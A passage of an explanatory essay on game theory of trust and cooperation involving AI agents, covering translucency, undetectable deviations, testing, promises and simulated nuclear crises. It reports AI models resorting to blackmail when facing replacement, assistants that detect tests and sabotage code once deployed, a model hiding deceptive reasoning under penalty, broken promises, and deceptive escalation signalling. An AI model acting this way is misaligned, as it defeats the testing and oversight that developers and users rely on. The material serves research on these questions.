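Suppose a player raises her number slightly, so that she becomes 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. Her opponent then becomes γ points more likely to cooperate. Against someone who cooperates half the time, she earns 1.5 on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so her own change costs her 1.5 per point. But she earns 4 on average when he cooperates and only 0.5 when he defects, so his change is worth 3.5 × γ to her. She gains overall if

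3.5 × γ > 1.5,

which means that γ must be greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that level, selfish learning starts to move both players towards defection. Above it, the same learning rule starts to move them towards cooperation. When Todorov and colleagues simulated four standard games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, behaviour changed close to the values that their general formula predicted.

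The threshold gives only the direction in which learning starts. A player might still gain by making a larger change later, so the researchers checked separately whether mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. It was an equilibrium when the players responded strongly to each other, but not in an example where they responded more weakly.

The basic model also assumes the most difficult part, that players will keep responding to each other, because its formula is fixed. In a version with a small neural network, learning also changed how strongly the players responded. When they started out responding 1.5 times as strongly to the other's number as to their own, they learned to cooperate and earned high payoffs. When they started out with no response, they didn't reliably learn to cooperate, although the network was capable of it.

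## Whether a counterpart can tell a real policy from a displayed one

Nobody can read a person's policy the way one program can read another's code, and most AI systems are little easier to read. A counterpart has to judge both by outward signs, and an agent that means to cheat will try to give the same signs as an honest one. The philosopher David Gauthier worked out how often honest people must recognise one another before they benefit from keeping their agreements.

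### Gauthier's condition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what benefits him most at the time, even if that means breaking an agreement. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she takes to be like herself and defects against everyone else. Gauthier had earlier assumed that people could see which kind they were dealing with. After the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out this assumption, Gauthier instead described people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

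Suppose a fraction r of the population is constrained. When two constrained people meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained person meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained person can expect

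1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

Mutual defection gives her 1, mutual cooperation adds 2 to that, and an exploiter takes the 1 away. A straightforward maximiser can expect 1 + 4rq, since he gains an extra 4 whenever he exploits someone. Being constrained is therefore better when

p ÷ q > 2 + (1 − r) ÷ 2r.

| Share of constrained people (r) | Smallest ratio of p to q |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
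| 1% | 51.5 |

If half the population is constrained, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained people earn 1.7 on average and straightforward people earn 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, constrained people earn 1.6 and straightforward people earn 1.8, so cheating becomes the better strategy. When constrained people are rare, they have to be very good at telling the two types apart to do better than straightforward people.

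Gauthier also argued that a constrained maximiser does better as long as she has some chance of finding a partner. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this by pointing out that the chance must be large enough for her gains from cooperation to outweigh her losses to cheats. It also argues that her skill at spotting cheats must be common knowledge, because a cheat who underestimates it will still try to cheat her.

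In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) allowed for another kind of mistake, in which one constrained person trusts another who fails to recognise her. He concluded that Gauthier's argument is still flawed because it arguably works only for a single newcomer to a population of people following fixed rules, and not when everyone is choosing what kind of person to be.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, raised a problem of timing. Suppose a constrained maximiser moves second, after her partner has cooperated. Her disposition to cooperate has already secured his cooperation, so she would now gain by dropping that disposition. A partner who foresees this will trust her only if he can tell both that she is disposed to cooperate and that the disposition is permanent. An AI agent's policy may be close to permanent in this sense, but only until somebody updates the agent.

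Later researchers built a similar idea into game theory. Standard theory assumes that if a player secretly changes her plan, the other player's plan stays the same. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) dropped this assumption. In *Translucent Players* (2016), a player thinks there is some probability α that the other will detect a planned defection and defect too. If she otherwise expects him to cooperate, defecting gives her a payoff of 5 with probability 1 − α and 1 with probability α. Cooperating gives her 3, so she has no reason to defect once α reaches 50%.

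### Deviations that nobody can see

At the other extreme, a player can replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but makes any move she likes, whatever the original program was and whatever it learns about the opponent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls these replacements undetectable deviations. It proves that if both players can make them and neither chooses a program at random, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game without transparency.

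To prove this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and the first player's program cooperates. She could replace it with one that looks the same to her opponent but defects. His program receives the same information, so it makes the same move. She now earns 5 instead of 3 if his program cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. She gains either way, so the two programs weren't in equilibrium. The same argument rules out any equilibrium in which the second player's program cooperates. That leaves mutual defection, which is stable because if both programs always defect, neither player can gain by replacing theirs.

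Facts about a program help an opponent decide whether to cooperate only if a program that was going to defect would have looked different. He may know who wrote the program and how long it is and still have no reason to cooperate, because a program that defects could have the same author and length.

Gauthier's condition leads to the same result. Suppose honest and dishonest people look alike, so an honest person trusts anyone she meets with probability a. A dishonest person then exploits her with probability q = a, and two honest people trust each other with probability p = a². The ratio of p to q is therefore a, which is at most 1, but the condition requires a ratio above 2.

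The theorem's assumption is strong, since it must hold for every program a player might submit. Even so, a signal that reveals something about behaviour may reveal too little to make cooperation stable. To find out how much is enough, the same researchers had the eight programs described earlier, including DUPOC and CUPOD, play with only partial information about one another. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1.

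Each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a high enough combined probability. The minimum combined probability was called the program's caution. Transparency was measured as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed.

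Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and information based on the programs' behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for full cooperation, or 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the programs' code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

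The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs took part and on how the researchers treated a few matches whose results nobody has been able to prove. The players also had to choose from a known list, so nobody could write a new program designed to pass for a cooperative one, as a real cheat would try to do. Because the researchers worry that AI systems that check one another could collude, they suggest controlling how much those systems can learn about each other.

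### Published rules

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, much as OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. A company could publish such a document whether or not its models followed it. Suppose half of all models follow a certain rule and every developer publishes that rule. A reader should still think a given model only 50% likely to follow it. If fear of lawsuits or embarrassment stops 60% of the developers whose models break the rule from publishing it, a model whose developer does publish it is 71% likely to follow it.

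Publishing a rule helps create that fear, because outsiders then know what to look for. Without a published rule, a user who sees a model do something odd can't tell whether the developer intended it.

A sincere developer can also fail to train its model as it intended, as OpenAI admits of its own models. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's own report of behaviour that no developer would publish as a policy. In that report, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it had reason to believe that another model would replace it.

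A model that follows its published rules perfectly can still be hard to predict, because the company that deploys it adds instructions that the counterpart can't see. A counterpart can therefore rely more on the Model Spec's hard rules, which those instructions can't override, than on its defaults. In the experiments by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the agents that broke most of their promises ran on the same model as the agents that kept nearly all of theirs, and differed only in their instructions.

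### Tests

A counterpart could test the agent instead of relying on what the developer has written, but the undetectable-deviations theorem applies here too. If the counterpart sees only how a program responds to certain test questions, the program's owner can change its response to every other question without the counterpart noticing. Tests can deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real interactions.

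Kovařík and colleagues use an example to show how much this matters. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that the assistant gains from sabotaging code once deployed.

If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of its tasks at random, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing all the tests, so a clean record would be almost conclusive evidence of alignment. But a misaligned assistant that can recognise the tests will behave well in all of them and sabotage the code afterwards. Since aligned and misaligned assistants would then all pass, the company should still put the chance of misalignment at 50%, however many tests it runs.

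Suppose instead that the tests look exactly like real work. A misaligned assistant then has to sabotage both at the same rate. If it gains only from sabotage, its best rate is about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. A pass lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%. A misaligned assistant that passes sabotages only about ten of the 10,000 real tasks, which limits the harm.

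Small differences between tests and real work can undo this. Suppose 1% of real tasks include something no test could contain, such as access to a live customer database. The assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one of these tasks, then sabotage all 100 or so of them, and more tests wouldn't catch it. A misaligned assistant may also do harm that the company can't tell from an honest mistake, and no number of tests would expose that either.

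This argument doesn't require an AI system to have intentions. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. In another of Kovařík's examples, researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to remove the ones that multiplied quickly by checking them at particular times. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

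A counterpart can make its tests more realistic than a laboratory's by using real deals. But the agent may guess from a deal's small size that it is a trial and that a bigger one will follow. An agent that honours every deal worth $100 may still cheat on the first one worth $100,000. The counterpart learns more if the agent can't tell which deals are trials, just as random inspections work better than scheduled ones.

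### Copies and new versions

An agent's past dealings are harder to fake than a test result, but the counterpart has to know which agent they belong to. Thousands of copies of one AI model can work at the same time. If they all follow the same policy and everyone hears how they behave, they can build a reputation much faster than separate people could. In the earlier example of the firm and its customers, at most six customers could hold out before the rest trusted the firm. A thousand copies with a shared record would also face at most six holdouts in total, whereas a thousand separate firms might face 6,000.

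Copies of an AI model may share a reputation while working for different people, which gives each user a reason to exploit it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people use the same model, and one of them tells her copy to cheat, earning 5 instead of 3. If the news gets out and lost trust lowers every user's payoff by 0.01, the group loses 10 while she gains 2. Her own share of the loss is only 0.01, so she cheats. The same problem will arise whenever users can change how a copy behaves and outsiders can't tell the copies apart.

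A developer can avoid some of this with rules that no user can override. Otherwise, a counterpart needs a separate record for each company that uses the model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two agents built on language models are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. They expect exact copies to be rare in practice.

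Each new version of an AI system raises MacIntosh's problem of permanence again. Suppose a counterpart is 95% sure that an agent honours its agreements, and each update has a 10% chance of ending that policy. After three updates without new evidence, the counterpart should be only about 69% sure that the policy still holds. The counterpart would need to see how the new version behaves before trusting it as much as the old one.

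A change in policy may also show up long after the update that caused it. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. During those months the updated printers still accepted the cartridges, so customers could not tell from the printers' behavior that they would later reject them.

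Reading the agent's program would reveal a delayed change like this one, if the reader understood the code. The reader would also have to be sure that the agent was running that program.

### Scores for similarity

AI agents can sometimes learn how alike they are without learning each other's policies. If two agents nearly always make the same choice, one that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defection earns more whatever the other does.

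An agent might treat a similarity score of s as the chance that the other agent will make the same choice, and assume that the other agent will otherwise defect. Cooperation is then worth 3s and defection 1, so it should cooperate if the score is above one third. If it assumes instead that the other agent will otherwise make the opposite choice, it should cooperate only if the score is above about 71%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in language models' written reasoning, the first much more often.

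Nine models received a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gave ten answers for each decision. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

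The source of the score had little effect on the models' behavior. Some scores measured how similarly two models had answered questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas and science, and the choice of subject made little or no difference to cooperation. The Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Anyone who can show such a model a high score, true or not, may be able to win its cooperation and then defect.

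An accurate score can also mislead if it doesn't measure the behaviour that matters. An agent could give the same answers as another on every science question and still defect in the game, and this deviation would be undetectable from the score.

The models cooperated more consistently when they read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity for themselves. But they tended to rate the other model as very similar, so a cheat might only need to write reasoning that sounds familiar. A model's reasoning can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when OpenAI penalised one of its models for showing deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs and continued the bad behaviour.

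### Promises

Promises between AI agents often carry some information, although a promise is even easier to fake than a similarity score. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all since superseded, in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the five, so each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.32 to the agent that gave it.

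When the agents couldn't talk, they contributed something 59% of the time. Public messages raised this to 92%, but private messages alone only to 70%. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, contributed less often with private messages than with none. The researchers think public messages set norms that the agents followed, while private ones led to side deals that nobody could enforce.

Some uncooperative agents were still honest. When each model was grouped only with copies of itself, with no messages and no manager, Grok 3 contributed only 16% of the time and Qwen Plus never contributed. Grok rarely said one thing and did another, with a deception rate of 0.9%, but Qwen broke 13.3% of its explicit promises, a far higher share than any other model. A counterpart could have planned around what Grok said it would do, even though it couldn't count on Grok to contribute.

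The researchers then let one agent in each group act as a manager that could reward and punish the others. Grok now contributed every time. Qwen contributed 56% to 76% of the time, depending on how the group got its manager, but the researchers still counted 13% to 33% of its promises as deceptive. The manager could see what each agent contributed, so punishment made Qwen more cooperative without making its promises reliable.

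Honesty also depended on the rules of the game. When the manager's punishments became anonymous, most models broke more promises. GPT-4o, which had broken none, broke 2.4%, and only DeepSeek V3 stayed as honest as before. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models offered private deals to win or keep it. Only two had made such deals when the job was unpaid. A counterpart who had watched these models only under the original rules would have trusted most of them too much under the new ones.

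## Whether known restraint is exploited

A counterpart who is certain that an agent's restraint is real can cooperate, because he has nothing to fear from the agent, or take advantage, because the agent won't retaliate. History offers few clean tests of which he will choose. Wellington thought British mercy had encouraged French garrisons to resist, but Napoleon had also ordered them to. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, and several groups have now studied how people treat cooperative machines and how AI models treat restrained rivals.

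### People who exploit cooperative machines

People generally cooperate less with machines than with one another. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether this is because people expect machines to be selfish, or because they expect machines to cooperate but feel freer to exploit them.

Their clearest evidence comes from a Trust game that 403 Americans played once each. The first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If she trusts him, he chooses between 70 points each and 100 for himself and none for her. Each participant knew whether the other player was a person or an AI. The researchers had the AI cooperate as often as people did in the same role.

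Second players thought an AI about as likely to trust them as a person (83% and 79%). But when the first player did trust them, 75% honoured a person's trust and only 34% honoured an AI's. Most of the other games showed a gap too:

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
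| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

In the Reciprocity game, the player who moves last has just received a favour that the other side had no selfish reason to grant. He can split the proceeds equally or take everything. Players who took everything felt less guilty if they had taken it from an AI.

The small gap in the Stag Hunt could be due to chance. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator outscores the cooperator but earns only 50 points instead of 100. People mostly didn't give up points to outscore the AI, so they seem to have exploited it in the other games to earn more points.

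When exploitation is this common, an AI earns fewer points on average by trusting people than by not trusting them. The first player can always keep 30 points, so trusting is worthwhile only if at least 43% of second players honour that trust. A person who trusted these Americans would earn 53 points on average, but an AI would earn only 24.

Each pair met only once, so fear of retaliation can't explain why most people honoured another person's trust. Something else, perhaps guilt, held them back, and it protected the AI much less. The AI was only as cooperative as an average person. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, who worked on the study, predicted in *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a news release from the university LMU, that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it is "cooperative no matter what". The experiments didn't test that directly, because nobody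 told the players that the AI would always cooperate.

Selfishness may not be the whole explanation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that, in all five of its games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when they faced an AI. One of these was a coordination game, in which players normally have nothing to gain by exploiting each other.

The effect also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. In Japan, 56% of second players honoured an AI's trust and 66% honoured a person's, a gap that could be due to chance. An AI that trusted them could expect 39 points, so trusting them was worthwhile. In the Prisoner's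 Dilemma, the Japanese players cooperated about equally often with people and with AI.

Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The researchers had predicted some exploitation in Japan, and a larger sample might still show a little. They collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before AI chatbots became common, and attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

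### Cars that always give way

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model encounters between pedestrians and cars that always stop for them. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians today usually wait even when they have the right of way, because they would suffer far more than the driver in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking. A self-driving car removes the doubt about the driver, so pedestrians can step out whenever it has room to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, he found that this could slow the cars so much in cities that fewer people would want them.

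The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the prediction depends on whether pedestrians can tell which cars are driving themselves. Suppose being hit is 100,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as crossing at once is good. He steps out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below one in 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000, he waits for them. If he can't tell the cars apart, he waits for all of them until more than 99% are self-driving. But if he can recognise self-driving cars, as he easily can with today's robotaxis, he can take advantage of the first one he meets.

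Two surveys fit the prediction. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes a survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they were more likely to cross in risky situations in front of a self-driving car than in front of a human-driven one. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted self-driving cars more were also more willing to cross. Both surveys measured what people said they would do.

Reports from the road are mostly anecdotes. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger said that a robotaxi won't compete for a lane and that other cars "dare to cut in front of it". Another, describing rides in Wuhan, said the robotaxi kept braking hard when other drivers changed lanes. In the InsideEVs article *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, the woman said she goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows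 it will stop. To show that drivers single out robotaxis, researchers would need to compare how often drivers do these things to robotaxis and to cautious human drivers.

Some of this behaviour may come from confusion. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes video research in which self-driving cars stopped for no clear reason, or seemed to wait for another car and then moved off just as that car did. A driver who pushes ahead of such a car may be unable to tell what it will do.

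A developer can make its cars less courteous without making them dangerous. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to let almost everyone go first, but had begun to drive more assertively by late 2025. To avoid hitting anyone, a car has to stop for a pedestrian who steps out, but it doesn't have to yield to every driver who reaches a stop sign after it. If drivers cut in less often after the cars become more assertive, that would suggest the drivers had been exploiting the courtesy.

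### Simulated nuclear crises

In the most complete test of restraint between AI models, Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. The actions ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, which he scored at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. Territory shifted towards whichever side escalated further, and a lead of 5 won the game. A nuclear move carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident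 that made it more extreme, and the rival never learned that it was an accident.

In nine games the scenario set no deadline, and in 12 it did. Leaving out the three games between copies, the results were:

| | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear posturing. Its rivals rated it highly credible in pursuing its stated aims more often than they did either other model, and they expected restraint from it. When it threatened more than it carried out, they learned to discount its threats. Claude observed in one game that GPT-5.2 had "bluffed on nuclear posturing twice". GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal, but that didn't help it against rivals who thought it wouldn't use the weapons. At one point it wrote that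 Claude was probably reading "restraint as weakness", but it didn't change its approach.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 often held back at first and then escalated sharply when it was about to lose. In one game against Gemini, it showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last of these, it signalled an escalation to 350 but acted at only 80. On the next turn it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, scored at 725, and an accident turned this into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a large conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said. On the second-to-last turn of another game, Claude was close to victory and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright.

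Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built up a reputation for restraint on purpose or played differently when a deadline was near. Either way, its rivals wrongly predicted that it would act near the deadline as it had before. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of accidents rather than by choice.

Claude also benefited from appearing restrained. When it acted at a low level (below 200), its action matched its signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time, and above 500 it did so 60% of the time. Its rivals could see this record but didn't adapt to it. Before one sudden escalation, Claude reasoned that its rivals "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses" (Payne 2026, *Shall we play a game?*). Gemini tried to seem unpredictable, much as Nixon had, and won only a third of its games.

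None of the models chose any of the eight options that gave ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Even after a nuclear move, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### Other explanations for the results

GPT-5.2's win rates, 0% without a deadline and 75% with one, come from only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference, its six wins would still all fall in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. The deadlines also came with different stories. A model might fight harder to save its regime than to reassure an ally, regardless of the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

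The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so a restrained state lost territory even to a rival that knew nothing about its policy. Claude's escalation typically peaked at about 850 with or without a deadline, and two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by turn 4, so Claude might have escalated just as far against a less restrained opponent. Showing that rivals exploited GPT-5.2's restraint would require comparing games in which they knew about it with games in which they didn't.

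Restraint did last when both sides practised it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost territory throughout.

An earlier tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros is in some ways better evidence of exploitation, because it used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides can gain by cooperating. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents in that tournament, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative and did very badly against hostile ones.

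The crisis games can't show how a promise to honour surrender would affect an opponent. A state that surrendered lost the game and got nothing in return, and its rival had no way to commit to better terms. The models therefore never faced a threat paired with a reliable assurance, which makes their refusal to concede less surprising. Newer models have also replaced the three that played.

### Later tests of AI models

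A model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and nobody could retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in at least 93% of runs in every version, including those in which its side was certain to win without a launch. In that same winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and never when it was in Japanese.

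In Touchent's game, as under Payne's deadlines, the model was told that no later round would follow. An agent that holds back only because it fears a future response has no reason to hold back in the last round, just as Selten's chain store had no reason to fight in the last town. But Touchent's prompt may have encouraged a launch in other ways, because it left out civilians and morality and described the model's leaders as expecting it to win.

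Models don't always give the same answer twice, either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about nuclear escalation, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A rival who had seen one of these models hold back once would often be wrong to expect it to do so again. The benchmark tested single decisions with no opponent, so it can't show whether anyone would exploit a restrained model.

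*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which AI agents can respond to one another. They build industry and weapons, and can seize industry from a neighbour that has fewer weapons. If they use up the shared environment, they all lose. The agents attacked more often when they could see what their neighbours had, but more of the environment survived. When they could announce planned attacks, fighting continued but the risk of extinction fell. Some announcements were false, even when the researchers hadn't given the agents permission to lie. Showing agents both the state of the environment and how honest their neighbours had been reduced environmental damage.

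These results suggest that visible weakness can invite attack, but weakness is different from restraint, since a strong agent can choose not to attack and a weak one may attack whenever it can. Reputations in this game also reflected whether agents did what they had announced, not whether they had spared anyone.

### Restraint joined to a response

An agent can be restrained in what it does first, in how hard it retaliates, or in both. Axelrod's tit for tat never defected first, but it retaliated after every defection. GPT-5.2 usually held back in the games without deadlines, even when it was losing. A cooperative machine in a game played only once can't retaliate at all. The studies that found exploitation mostly tested agents like the last two, so they give little reason to expect others to exploit an agent known to answer each violation with a limited penalty.

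In the Trust game, that penalty can be as small as one round without trust. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly, and the machine responds to a betrayal by refusing to trust in the next round and then trusting again. A player who betrays it gains 30 points at once, getting 100 instead of 70, but loses 40 in the next round, getting 30 instead of 70. Betrayal therefore leaves him worse off if the next round matters to him more than 75% as much as the current one.

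The closest evidence comes from *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,152 participants, mostly Chinese students, played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. Some played against people and others against GPT-4, which took on one of three characters. The cooperative character consistently cooperated, the selfish one usually defected, and the fair one usually cooperated but put its own interests slightly ahead of its partner's.

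Participants who knew they were facing a machine cooperated with the fair character about as often as people did with one another. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative character, although it kept its promises. The fair character sometimes broke its promises, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Across all the machines, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises.

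Wang and colleagues suggest that people cooperate with partners who are ready to stop cooperating when others don't cooperate. Their evidence is only a correlation, and the characters differed in other ways, including how they wrote. Participants also believed that they had a new partner each round, so a defection by the fair character wasn't a punishment for something they had done to it. The results make it less likely that unconditional kindness is the best way for a machine to win cooperation, but they don't isolate the effect of knowing how a partner will respond.

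### An experiment to separate the two

A repeated Trust game could isolate that effect. The machine would always be the first player, and after every round there would be a 90% chance of another, so that no player could plan around a last round. The researchers would assign each participant to a machine with one of three policies. The table gives the total points that a participant could expect from honouring the machine's trust every time or betraying it every time:

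| Machine's policy | Participant always honours trust | Participant always betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts | 700 | 1,000 |
| Refuses to trust for one round after each betrayal | 700 | 668 |
| Never trusts again after a betrayal | 700 | 370 |

Half of the participants in each group would read the machine's policy before they started, and the others would learn it by playing. The first round would be especially useful, because only those who had read the policy would know what to expect. If people exploit restraint of any kind, those who read that the machine refuses to trust for only one round after a betrayal should betray it about as often as those who read that it always trusts. If people exploit restraint only when betrayal brings no response, the first group should betray the machine much less often than the second. A third group of readers, facing a machine that never trusts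 again after a betrayal, would show whether the harsher penalty deters more betrayal than the mild one.

About 80 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between American and Japanese players. Other groups could play against a human partner who followed the same policy, to test whether people still treat machines differently from humans when they know how their partner will respond.

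Researchers could test AI models in a similar way by replacing one side in Payne's crises with a program that follows a fixed policy. One version would never use nuclear weapons. Another would never use them first but would answer each nuclear strike with one of the same size. Researchers would tell the rival model the policy in half of the games and run every scenario both with and without a deadline. Because models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, each combination would need many repeats.

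Testing a promise to honour surrender would also require rules that make surrender worth something. A state that surrendered might keep part of its score if the winner spared it and lose everything if the winner didn't. The researchers could then compare how often a losing model surrenders when it knows its rival's program always spares states that surrender, when it knows the program spares only those that surrender before a deadline, and when it doesn't know the rival's policy.
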